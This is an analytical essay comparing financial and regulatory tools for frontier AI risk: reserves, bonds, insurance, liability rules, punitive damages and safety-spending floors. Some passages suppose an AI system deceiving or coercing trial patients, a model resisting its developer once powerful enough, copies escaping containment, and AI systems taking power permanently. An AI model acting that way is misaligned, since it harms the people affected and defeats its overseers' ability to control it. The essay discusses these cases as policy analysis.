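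Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, doubts that this is the industry's main problem. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act much as before if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20bn in cash, or even $80bn. The guess is plausible because both companies are racing for a market that their backers expect to be enormous. A reserve would also do little to change the incentives of a company like Alphabet, which already has far more than $20bn to lose.

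### A reserve on token revenue

A former investment bank trader proposed the most direct copy of bank capital requirements in a 2026 online post. Each developer would hold a reserve equal to a percentage of its token revenue, with the percentage depending on the model. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads or writes, and developers charge for many of their services by the token. The last column applies his illustrative rates to a developer with $50bn in token revenue.

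| Type of model | Reserve, as a share of token revenue | Reserve on $50bn |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow system whose outputs are mostly provable | 1% to 3% | $0.5bn to $1.5bn |
| General system that has passed audits and outside testing | 5% to 10% | $2.5bn to $5bn |
| Highly capable system whose reasoning nobody can verify | 20% to 35% or more | $10bn to $17.5bn |

The largest of these reserves would cover most of a $20bn harm, but only about 0.1% of the $13tn epidemic in the earlier example.

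The yearly cost to shareholders is much smaller than the reserve. If they expect a return of 12% and the reserve earns 4% in government bonds, each $1bn set aside costs them $80m a year. For the developer in the table, the cost would be $800m to $1.4bn a year in the top tier and $200m to $400m in the middle one, so moving from the top tier to the middle one would save at least $400m a year. That could fund a good deal of safety research, or a good deal of lobbying over where the assessors draw the line.

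Revenue is a poor measure of danger. Like the FRONTIER Act's stricter tiers, a reserve based on revenue would miss a developer that used a powerful model only for its own research. A developer that halved its prices and doubled its sales would need the same reserve for twice as much use. The tiers also measure danger poorly, because they mostly favour models whose behaviour people can check. If its outputs were narrow and predictable, the biology start-up's model might qualify for the lowest tier even though it could design a dangerous pathogen.

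The trader accepts that formal proofs do not show that a model is safe, and wants independent researchers to combine them with other tests. He also expects the reserve for an opaque model to grow faster than revenue as models improve, but with fixed percentages that would happen only when a model moved up a tier. When a reader objected that the worst harms are not financial, he agreed, but said money was probably the only leverage policymakers have, which overlooks their power to delay a release.

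### Posted bonds

A company that posts a bond deposits money, or buys a guarantee from a financial firm, and forfeits the bond if it fails to meet a specified obligation. Governments often require bonds from mining and drilling companies, because a company that goes bankrupt could otherwise leave the public to pay for cleaning up its site.

Bonds have often been too small. *Fueling Failure*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen on the largest US oil and gas bankruptcies of 2018 to 2020, found that the drillers had bought $281m of bonds against environmental liabilities they estimated at $1.6bn. An outside estimate of the cost of cleaning up their wells was as high as $10.3bn. Texas bases the size of a company's bond on how many wells it has, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. This rule is simple but a poor guide to the cost of plugging the wells.

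There is seldom much to collect afterwards. "If the money is gone, the money is gone," said a bankruptcy lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026). Remnant, a small oil operator, arrived in New Mexico in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years, leaving 401 wells. Its managers had moved assets and liabilities between companies they ran, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*.

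Coal mining shows the risk of accepting a company's promise instead of a bond. US federal law requires mining companies to post bonds for restoring the land, but it has let financially strong companies guarantee the work themselves. Three of the largest, Alpha, Arch and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2bn of these guarantees outstanding. Large AI developers would probably ask for the same exemption, citing their own financial strength.

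Officials collected too little in bonds for plugging wells, even though engineers can estimate the cost. Nobody can make a comparable estimate of the harm an AI model might do. A bond would therefore work better if the developer forfeited it for breaking a specific duty, such as testing a model before release or reporting a serious incident. Officials could then base the amount on what the developer would gain by breaking that duty. If skipping the tests would earn a developer $400m, and officials would catch it half the time, a bond of more than $800m would make skipping them unprofitable. A smaller developer would have less to gain, so its bond could be smaller.

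Such a bond resembles a fine paid in advance. It would not compensate the victims of a large disaster, but the company could not escape it through bankruptcy.

### Catastrophe bonds

The AI Frontiers proposal for catastrophe bonds would have a separate legal entity keep investors' money in safe assets and release some or all of it to pay for the damage after a defined disaster. The likely buyers are hedge funds and specialist funds that already hold bonds covering hurricanes and earthquakes.

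The hardest part is defining the disaster that triggers payment. A court judgment against the developer would be accurate, but victims could wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow quicker payment but might not reliably indicate a catastrophe. Payment could also begin when losses across the industry passed a set total. Nobody would then need to work out whose model was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of others' failures. AI Frontiers suggests putting the money in escrow after a measurable event and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

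Funds like to hold hurricane bonds because hurricanes seldom move the stock market, but an AI disaster would probably push down AI shares just as the bonds covering it lost their value. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by also betting against technology shares. They would probably want a higher return on the bonds to cover the cost.

Each developer would pay investors a return that included a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety, so safer companies would pay less. This is a weak incentive because the amounts are small. AI Frontiers assumes each of five developers would pay about $10m a year, and a company earning tens of billions of dollars would hardly notice if a bad score doubled that. The bond would also protect the company's owners from part of the loss. The audits and public risk data that investors would demand might do more for safety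 than the price. Regulators could also make the bonds a condition of a licence. AI Frontiers thinks such requirements and growing confidence could expand the market to between $3bn and $5bn within years.

### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's 1986 example, a person with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have to bear. If the law requires such a person to buy cover, the premium makes them take more of the expected harm into account. A person with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1m of harm expects to pay only $1,000 in damages, but would have to pay $5,000 for $500,000 of cover.

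An insurer can reward precautions with a lower premium if it can observe them. Otherwise, insurance makes people less careful because someone else will pay, and Shavell finds that a simple asset requirement may be better.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a 2001 Texas law that made oil and gas drillers buy private insurance for damage that exceeded their own assets. Insurers based premiums partly on a driller's safety history, according to the American Economic Association. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms' environmental results improved substantially while their production fell. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. But an AI insurer would have no past catastrophes to examine in the way Texas insurers could examine a driller's past spills.

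According to Trout's study, insurers put more effort into a few large policies than into many small ones, and those that specialise in one industry or are owned by their policyholders regulate better than general insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for poor performance. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. Later accident records supported the insurers' estimate. They may not have been especially far-sighted, though, since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island had already happened in 1979.

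Insurers handle unforeseen dangers badly. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, standard commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5bn, and many then withdrew the cover or raised prices steeply. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers, who had planned for epidemics, coped fairly well, but insurers that covered business interruption took heavy losses. Insurers also struggle with harm that appears years later and with crime, because attackers adapt. Insurance therefore suits accidents during a developer's own tests better than criminal use of its model.

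Trout applies this to two designs for an AI mandate:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and users of AI | A few frontier developers |
| Typical cover | About $100m | At least $2bn |
| Catastrophes | Insurers may exclude them | Insurers must cover the ones that the law names |
| Insurer owned by the developer | Allowed | Banned |
| Likely result | Competing insurers charge too little and wait for data | One specialist insurer studies the risk |

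He prefers the narrow mandate but expects insurers to resist it. They might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit, and would probably refuse to sell much more than $500m. Officials could encourage developers to form a jointly owned insurer, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a pool if the developers did not. A joint insurer would reward its members for preventing accidents, although a flaw shared by several members could lead to several claims at once.

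At an annual premium of 10%, $2bn of cover would cost $200m a year. That is 0.3% of revenue for a company with revenue of $60bn, but half the revenue of one with $400m. If the law included smaller companies, Trout would let the required cover rise with a developer's activity. He would ban developer-owned insurers because the richest companies would otherwise insure themselves, learn nothing from the process and leave smaller rivals to find cover on their own.

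### Strict liability

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, includes a model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would make developers strictly liable when a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused at least $1bn of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims would have to show only that the developer caused the harm, not that it failed to take reasonable care, as they must under a negligence rule. The institute reasons that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the company.

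The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could collect the whole sum from any of them. Developers could not use contracts to push the cost onto customers, or avoid it by arguing that the model acted on its own. A company that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered versions. The bill excludes narrow tools, so it would not cover the biology start-up's model.

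Strict liability by itself does nothing about companies that cannot pay, and Shavell's 1986 paper found that it gives them less reason to take care than negligence does. In the earlier example, the safeguard saves the owners $10m a year under strict liability, because they would still be liable for any disaster that happened despite the safeguard. Under a negligence rule that required the safeguard, buying it would free them from all liability and save 1% × $2bn = $20m, which is more than the $15m it costs. The negligence calculation assumes that a court knows which safeguards are reasonable, and for a new kind of model it may not.

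Trout favours strict liability because it leaves insurers few ways to cut their costs other than preventing harm. Under negligence, they can also cut costs by helping clients win in court or by keeping the industry's usual standards low. This is a good reason to combine the institute's rule with compulsory insurance. The institute's summary of its bill mentions no duty to hold insurance or assets, so a developer with $2bn could still cause $20bn of harm and pay a tenth of it.

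### Gaming, incumbents and the measurement of risk

Companies can game all five instruments, and most are easier for a rich company to bear. The table shows the most obvious weakness of each.

| | How a developer might game it | Whom it favours | What officials or investors must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token reserve | Keep a dangerous model for internal use, or argue for a lower tier | Companies that earn money in other ways | The tier of each model |
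| Bond for a specific duty | Hide the breach, or offer a promise instead of money | Companies with spare cash | The gain from cheating and the chance of getting caught |
| Catastrophe bond | Negotiate a trigger that rarely applies | Companies large enough to attract investors | The chance of the trigger and each developer's safety |
| Compulsory insurance | Use its own insurer, or accept wide exclusions | Rich companies, if they can insure themselves | A premium for each developer |
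| Strict liability | Keep valuable assets in a separate company | Companies with little to lose | Nothing in advance, but courts must decide cause and damage |

A bias towards large companies is not always bad for safety, since the larger drillers who took over production in Texas had better records. There is no similar evidence that large AI developers are safer than small ones, and a reserve that drove out small developers would also remove competition.

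### Harms up to some tens of billions of dollars

For harms in this range, money can still cover much of the damage. If a model's failure caused $15bn of damage to hospitals and power companies, a developer with a $10bn reserve and $2bn of insurance could pay $12bn at once and the rest from its other assets. A start-up with $1bn of assets and the same insurance could pay only $3bn. To protect victims equally, officials would have to demand more from the start-up than from its rival, or stop it from running models that could do so much damage.

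Owners keep their incentive to prevent losses only if their own money covers those losses first. An insurance policy that began paying after the first $1bn of losses would preserve that incentive, and a reserve or bond funded by the owners would have a similar effect. A catastrophe bond that paid from the first dollar of losses would weaken it.

Trout expects that insurers would still price risk, but crudely, setting premiums by things they can check, such as the size of a company and where customers use its models. That would make it more expensive to sell a model widely, which may help if competition is pushing developers to release too much too soon. But a careful company would pay about as much as a careless one of the same size until insurers learned to recognise better safeguards.

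Supervisors would learn very little from the size of a developer's reserve. They would learn more if an insurer sharply raised the developer's premium or refused to renew its policy, provided that the insurer was acting on an inspection of the company and not just on losses elsewhere. Insurers are subject to capital rules, and their regulators intervene more as their capital falls. Those regulators could therefore act when an AI insurer's capital fell, but that capital would measure the insurer's ability to pay a claim, not the risk that a developer was about to cause one.

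## Irreversible harm and the missing loss-absorbing buffer

Reserves, bonds and insurance can pay for a good part of the damage when an AI failure costs tens of billions of dollars. Critics of the comparison with banking worry more about harms that no sum of money would repair. Their argument runs like this:

1. A buffer works because someone can pay a loss out of it, and the system then carries on.
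2. Some harms from AI would end the system or change it permanently.
3. No reserve could pay for those harms.
4. Therefore, rules built on buffers give false assurance about the worst dangers.

Bank capital absorbs losses, but regulators have never expected it to cover all of them. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes the loss of a bank's whole loan book in one year as highly unlikely, and holding capital against it as economically inefficient. Under the committee's 99.9% standard, regulators accept about a 0.1% chance each year that a given bank will become insolvent. They can tolerate this because other banks survive and finance has further protection beyond capital.

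Whether AI could do permanent harm on the largest scale is a matter of forecasting. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Publishing AI papers doesn't teach people to forecast, and the answers varied with the wording of the question. But the argument depends only on the chance being too large to ignore.

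The claim that no reserve could pay is true of extinction and only partly true of smaller disasters.

### Three degrees of irreversibility

A harm is irreversible if restoring what people lost is impossible or would require more sacrifice than they could bear. Every death meets this definition, so regulators also need to ask whether the survivors could still run their society and correct its mistakes.

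| | Great but recoverable | Unrecoverable but bounded | Extinction or permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An AI-assisted attack shuts down a power grid for weeks | An AI-assisted epidemic kills a million people | AI systems kill everyone, or take power that people can never regain |
| What people could do afterwards | Rebuild | Compensate families and prevent a repeat | Nothing that restores their position |
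| What a reserve could pay for | Much of the damage | A small part of the loss | Nothing |

In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, lists three kinds of harm for which a court could not make anyone pay: extinction, disasters that stop the legal system from working, and harms too costly for any company or insurer to cover. He says current insurance policies reach a maximum of about $10bn. At $10m a life, that would cover about 1,000 deaths, far fewer than the million in the table.

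The argument about false assurance is strongest for extinction and permanent loss of control. After the epidemic, by contrast, courts could still punish the developer and legislators could still change the law. But bounded harms are hard to distinguish from permanent ones. Dictatorships usually fall eventually, so an AI-assisted seizure of power would be permanent only if it also eliminated the ways people get rid of dictators.

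### The layers behind bank capital

When a bank's capital runs out, deposit insurance protects its customers. The FDIC guarantees up to $250,000 per depositor at each US bank from a fund that banks pay into, and it can refill the fund. In 2020 the fund was below the legal minimum of 1.35% of insured deposits, so the FDIC adopted an eight-year plan to rebuild it. The fund reached 1.36% by mid-2025, three years early, according to RegReport's *Profitability down for banks at midyear continuing decline from year ago* (2025). Banks paid in another $3.0bn in the last quarter of 2025, according to Gentry's *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board*.

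The closest match for AI is a proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) that would make AI companies jointly cover damages that the responsible company could not pay. Each would owe a share proportional to its risk, which officials might estimate from its computing power and AI revenue, much as the FDIC uses formulas to set banks' premiums. If a developer caused $20bn of harm and could pay only $2bn, a rival with 40% of the remaining companies' combined risk would owe $7.2bn. This would give companies a reason to care about each other's safety, although computing power and revenue are poor measures of how careful a company is.

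*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests adding the government as a last layer, as US law does for nuclear accidents. Insurers cover roughly the first $500m of those losses, the nuclear industry together covers about $13bn more, and the government stands behind the rest. Private layers of that size would pay about a thousandth of the $13tn loss from the epidemic in the table. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed schemes can leave the public with the losses and companies with the profits. That danger is real, but a government would probably help the victims of a large disaster anyway, so it is better off charging developers in advance and attaching safety conditions.

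Central banks, as lenders of last resort, deal with a different problem, a sound bank that has run short of cash. They lend against the bank's assets and cannot run out of money because they create it. Mehta admits that AI has no lender of last resort and that nothing equivalent could help once a misaligned system had spread. A government could lend to a bankrupt developer to keep its service running for hospitals, but that would do nothing about a dangerous model. The nearest equivalent may be stockpiles of vaccines and spare power grid equipment, which governments can use up in an emergency and then refill.

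Regulators can also close a failed bank in an orderly way, often by selling it over a weekend so that customers can use their accounts on Monday. The largest banks must write "living wills" that explain how they could fail without wrecking the rest of the financial system. Mehta proposes similar plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model, partly because writing one would reveal who depends on the model. Such a plan works only while the developer controls every copy. Mehta notes that some companies promised in early policies to halt work under certain conditions, and that Anthropic replaced its version in 2026.

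Mehta also considers the objection that his own design could give false assurance, because its ratios and tiers copy the appearance of rigour without the conditions that make such tools work in banking. He answers that he copies the function of each banking tool, not its form, and that regulators should test and correct his measures in pilot exercises. This is a fair answer to doubts about measurement, but it doesn't supply the missing layers. More testing and audits make a disaster less likely, whereas capital also pays for the loss after it happens. Legislators could easily miss this difference when they hear the word "buffer".

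### Costs that a developer pays beforehand

Defenders of reserves reply that a reserve changes behaviour before any harm occurs. AI Frontiers argues this for catastrophe bonds, which it expects to reduce the risk of extinction as well as the risk of the disasters they cover. A reader commented that after the catastrophes people worry about, "there will be no courts, no measurement, no industry".

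If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay out a reserve or collect it. The threat of losing a $10bn reserve also adds little deterrence for owners who would be dead. But a developer bears some costs every year in which nothing goes wrong, such as a bond's safety surcharge or the roughly $80m a year that shareholders give up on each $1bn set aside. If safer models reduce those costs, the developer still has an incentive to make its models safer. The reserve then works like a tax, even though it could never pay for the harm.

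Trout explicitly proposes such a charge in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). Developers would pay the government a fee for each large training run, set according to its risk. He concedes that governments could not pay for an existential disaster either. He wants to avoid a mistake in the nuclear scheme, which set fees by a plant's maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to run the plant more carefully.

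To estimate the risk, officials would survey experts, including developers. Respondents would give their own estimates and predict everyone else's. The survey would pay most for answers that turned out to be more common than predicted, which rewards honesty if most other respondents are honest. Officials could leave out a developer's own estimate when they set its fee. The survey might collect knowledge that companies would not otherwise share, but honest experts can still be wrong about an event that has never happened.

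### Weil's punitive damages

Weil would instead use lawsuits over smaller harms. If an AI system caused an injury that a court could compensate, and the same fault might have led to a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. His example in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* is a system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them, who fall ill and sue. The formula for each plaintiff is:

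punitive damages = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could pay for, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or releasing the system. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is all the payable harm the system was likely to cause. E is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against an injury also reduce the unpayable risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. EP is the elasticity for the plaintiff's injury, and EA is the average elasticity for all the payable harms.

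Suppose the system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $13m a life, the expected harm, N, is $1.3bn. A deceived patient lost $2m out of total payable harm of $200m, and the elasticity is 1 for the deception and 0.5 on average. The patient would receive $1.3bn × 1% × 2 = $26m in punitive damages. A patient who lost the same amount to an ordinary dosing error, which has an elasticity of 0.2, would receive $5.2m. The developer would therefore gain most by fixing the fault more closely tied to the catastrophic risk. Preventing only some of the lawsuits would not reduce the developer's punitive damages much, because the remaining plaintiffs would share the whole of N.

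US law is a serious obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that no precedent allows them for harm that never occurred. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and the $26m is 13 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the changes.

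Trout adds that courts' estimates would vary widely, and that companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety work. Weil replies that juries' estimates can be imprecise as long as they are not biased in one direction, and argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that every approach to AI risk has the same estimation problem.

The size of the awards may be a bigger problem. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add more than $100bn to N in the example. Many developers could not pay that, so the judgment-proof problem would return. Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as a system's dangerous abilities increase, but he estimates that insurers will cover about a tenth of that sum.

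The scheme also needs small accidents to happen first. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil concedes that it would not work for dangers that give no such warning. A model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist its developer would produce no lawsuits before then. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil's remedy is to give the elasticity heavy weight in the formula, so the outcome would depend on the number that juries would find hardest to estimate.

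### Buffers made of time, containment or unused capability

A developer could hold a reserve of time rather than money. A company six months ahead of its rivals can spend two months on extra tests and still lead. Delay is useful when people expect to learn more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage, because people who make it lose the chance to act on what they learn later. But the lead shrinks as rivals catch up, and caution doesn't restore it. To rebuild it, the company needs faster research or an agreement that slows everyone.

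Containment is closer to a true buffer. A company might keep a model on an isolated network, restrict its tools and require a person to approve risky actions. If one barrier fails, the others may hold while the company repairs it. OpenAI did something like this in September, when it paused some training after a model got limited internet access. But a dollar of capital can cover any kind of loss, while a single software flaw or sufficiently capable model might defeat several barriers at once. Repairs also can't restore the buffer once a copy of the model has escaped.

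The developer can also keep a margin by allowing a model to do less than it can, for example by limiting its tools or the number of users. This margin shrinks when the developer relaxes the limits or when users discover how to get more out of the model. The developer cannot restore the margin for an open-weight model. It can do so within hours for a model on its own servers, although customers who rely on the lost features will object.

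### Small risks that repeat

If the chance of a disaster is p each year, the chance of at least one in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance each year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |

The middle row uses 0.1%, the yearly chance of insolvency that the Basel Committee accepts for a bank. Among 100 such banks, about ten would fail within a century, and the rest would take over their customers. The same yearly risk of human extinction gives about a one in ten chance of extinction within a century. If five developers each created that risk independently, the chance over the century would be about 39%.

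These figures assume that the yearly chance stays the same. If it started at 0.1% and fell by a tenth each year, the total chance over all future years would be only about 1%. A level of risk that would be intolerable if permanent may therefore be tolerable for a short period.

Limits control cumulative risk better than fees do. A company that pays a fee can run the risk again next year, and will do so for as long as the business is profitable, whereas a limit can cover the whole period. To keep the risk over a century below about 1%, the industry as a whole would have to stay under 0.01% a year.

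A fee that fully reflected a 0.01% chance of extinction would have the same effect as a limit. At $13m a life, it would be more than $10tn a year, which amounts to a ban. A fee of $1bn would match a chance of only about 1 in 100 million. Officials cannot observe a 0.01% chance, so a practical limit would have to apply to something they can check, such as whether a company gave an untested model access to its own training systems.

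Critics of precaution point out that delay also causes deaths, which are irreversible too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation creates risks of its own. He still supports a narrower principle for catastrophes. Suppose releasing a model would make a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year available one year sooner. If the release carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, the expected deaths would be about 8 million, and waiting would be clearly better. At 1 in 100,000, they would be about 82,000, and release would be slightly better if only people alive today count. Nobody yet knows which estimate is closer to the truth.

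The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and recovering from them. This is a good argument against heavy restrictions on AI where the likely harms are recoverable, and a weaker one where the harm would be an epidemic. It does not support risking extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

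## Required safety spending and risk-weighted safety buffers

Bank regulators require capital, but no financial reserve could repair the worst harms from AI. Two proposals would instead require safety work, which can make those harms less likely. The first is a spending floor, a minimum share of a developer's money or computing power that must go to safety. The second would give each model a set of risk scores and tighten the restrictions on it as the scores worsen. Nobody has yet tried either on a real developer.

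### A minimum share for safety

In October 2023, a group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A revised version of their proposal, published in *Science* in May 2024, estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. The request had no legal force, and the one-third figure was a judgment about priorities rather than an estimate of what safety research would cost.

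In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively proposed a more detailed safety spending requirement in *How to pace the US frontier*. A developer would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if the company used all of it on capabilities, and rise once the rule seemed to be producing useful safety research. Computing power donated to safety nonprofits would also count toward the minimum.

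These floors are shares of different totals. Suppose a developer uses $30bn of computing power a year: $13.5bn for customers, $15bn for capability research and $1.5bn for safety research. Excluding salaries, its research budget is $16.5bn.

| Floor | Safety research required | Extra needed |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the research budget | $5.5bn | $4bn |
| 25% of all computing power | $7.5bn | $6bn |
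| 5% of all computing power | $1.5bn | None |

Recent US plans mostly rely on other tools. The FRONTIER Act uses published safety frameworks, audits and licensed verifiers. The economist Li Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the White House accord of September 2026 sets no amount of computing power for safety research. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project post argued that no existing US statute explicitly mentions how companies allocate computing power, so a president who wanted a floor without a new law would probably have to stretch emergency or wartime powers. The AI Futures Project accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress.

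### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. This was a fixed amount, not a continuing share. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it had pledged 20 units, or five a year if spread evenly. If it later used 500 units a year, those five would be 1% of the total.

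The team that was to receive the computing power lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had turned down many of its requests for chips. OpenAI had not published figures for the team's computing power, so outsiders could not verify how much it had received.

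A legal minimum for safety spending would need details that the pledge lacked, such as whether the total grows with the company, how much is due each year and who verifies the spending.

### What developers spend now

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety, one of the few such figures a company has published. According to Gan, the estimate covers a single week and relies on best-effort labels. The figure would be lower in a week with a large training run than in a quiet one. In October Anthropic told investors that it manages its computing power as one pool, which it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A company that manages computing power this way does not yet keep the accounts that a required minimum level of safety spending would need.

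Outsiders can estimate a developer's total computing power more easily than the share used for safety. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much computing power five large developers use for research and for running models. Gan collects estimates of this kind, which put research at about three-quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024 and about half in 2025, and at about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025. At Anthropic's share, 6% of research computing power is less than 4% of total computing power.

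Another approach is to count publications. The blog post *safety blogs* used a Google language model to judge from titles alone whether 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind were about safety. Another copy of the post, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, warns that an index of papers is not comparable with a company's blog. The method also measures what companies choose to publish, which may differ from how they use their chips.

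Safety testing costs far less than any of the proposed spending floors. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that a large company might spend $25m on tests for dangerous abilities, about a thousandth of the cost of training a frontier model. Even if this rough guess is ten times too low, most of the money under a 25% floor would go to research rather than testing.

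### The same work as product or as safety

A minimum for safety spending depends on what counts as safety work, and much of that work also improves products. Training models on human feedback, for example, began largely as safety research at OpenAI and DeepMind and later became a standard way to make chatbots more useful.

Suppose the developer with the $16.5bn research budget spends $4.5bn of its $15bn for capability research on training that improves how well its models follow instructions, including instructions to refuse dangerous requests. If officials count that work as product development, safety is 9% of the research budget, far below a one-third floor. If they count it as safety, the share is 36% and the company complies without changing anything.

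Companies relabel expenses when the law rewards a particular kind of spending. China offered a lower tax rate to companies whose research spending exceeded a set share of sales. The economists Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu estimated in 2021 that about a quarter of the resulting increase in reported research spending was relabelled administrative expense. Tax officials had an established definition of research, but safety research has no comparable definition.

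The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to distinguish safety research from capability research, and suggests a rule that doesn't depend on the distinction. Companies would have to publish the results of everything they did with the computing power they were required to spend on safety research, and most of the code. A company that used this computing power to improve its products would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors with access to the full records would approve exceptions for material such as code that reveals how a model is built.

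This is cleverer than asking auditors to judge motives, but the group acknowledges a drawback. A company might keep its newest methods out of its safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less informative about the models that matter. Some safety results, such as a reliable way past a model's safeguards, would also help attackers. The group's alternative is to keep the research private and have auditors estimate how much it improved the company's models, so that officials could adjust the floor.

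In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose that regulators exclude work done only to reduce risks to society when adding up what a developer spends on a model to see whether it crosses a legal threshold. Like a safety spending requirement, this exemption gives developers a reason to label their work as safety. They would require an itemised report that auditors can check, with a justification for each exemption, and they accept that some grey areas will remain.

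### A model of who should give up computing power

Extra safety research has to take computing power from something else. Gan's paper, dated November 2026, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. It models one developer that divides its computing power into shares for capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i):

x + s + i = 1

The starting shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The model covers the period from when AI can do all of a company's programming to when it outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task, which takes 18 months at the starting shares. Total computing power doubles every six months. The pace of capability research depends on the square root of the computing power it receives, so halving its share would cut the pace to about 71% of what it would otherwise be and delay the end of the period by 4.1 months.

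Danger rises as models become more capable, and accumulated safety knowledge reduces it. The rate at which knowledge grows depends on the safety share:

rate of learning = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated computing power, because a company learns something just by studying the models it has deployed. Doubling the safety share to 10% raises the rate from 1 to about 1.2. If H is the danger added up over the whole period, then:

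chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

Gan sets the danger so that this chance is 75% at the starting shares, taking the figure from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project.

In the main case, the regulator may reduce the value customers receive during the period by at most 11.5%. That value depends on the square root of customers' share, so the smallest share they can be left with satisfies √(i ÷ 45%) = 0.885, which gives i = 35.2%. If all of safety's increase comes from customers' share, safety gains the other 9.8 points and has 14.8%.

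| Rule | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shares | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, mostly early | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Capability research pays, constant shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

Safety research works best early in the period because knowledge gained then reduces all later danger. The early rule in the table switches to the lower safety share after 30% of the capability progress has occurred. A legal floor fixed at one percentage would miss this gain.

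Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the computing power that research will no longer need. Whether computing power for safety should come only from customers or also from capability research therefore depends on how much of that freed power customers could use. In the main case, it should come only from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of all computing power when the period ends. Below that share, capability research should contribute too, as in the last row of the table, where customers can never use more than 45%.

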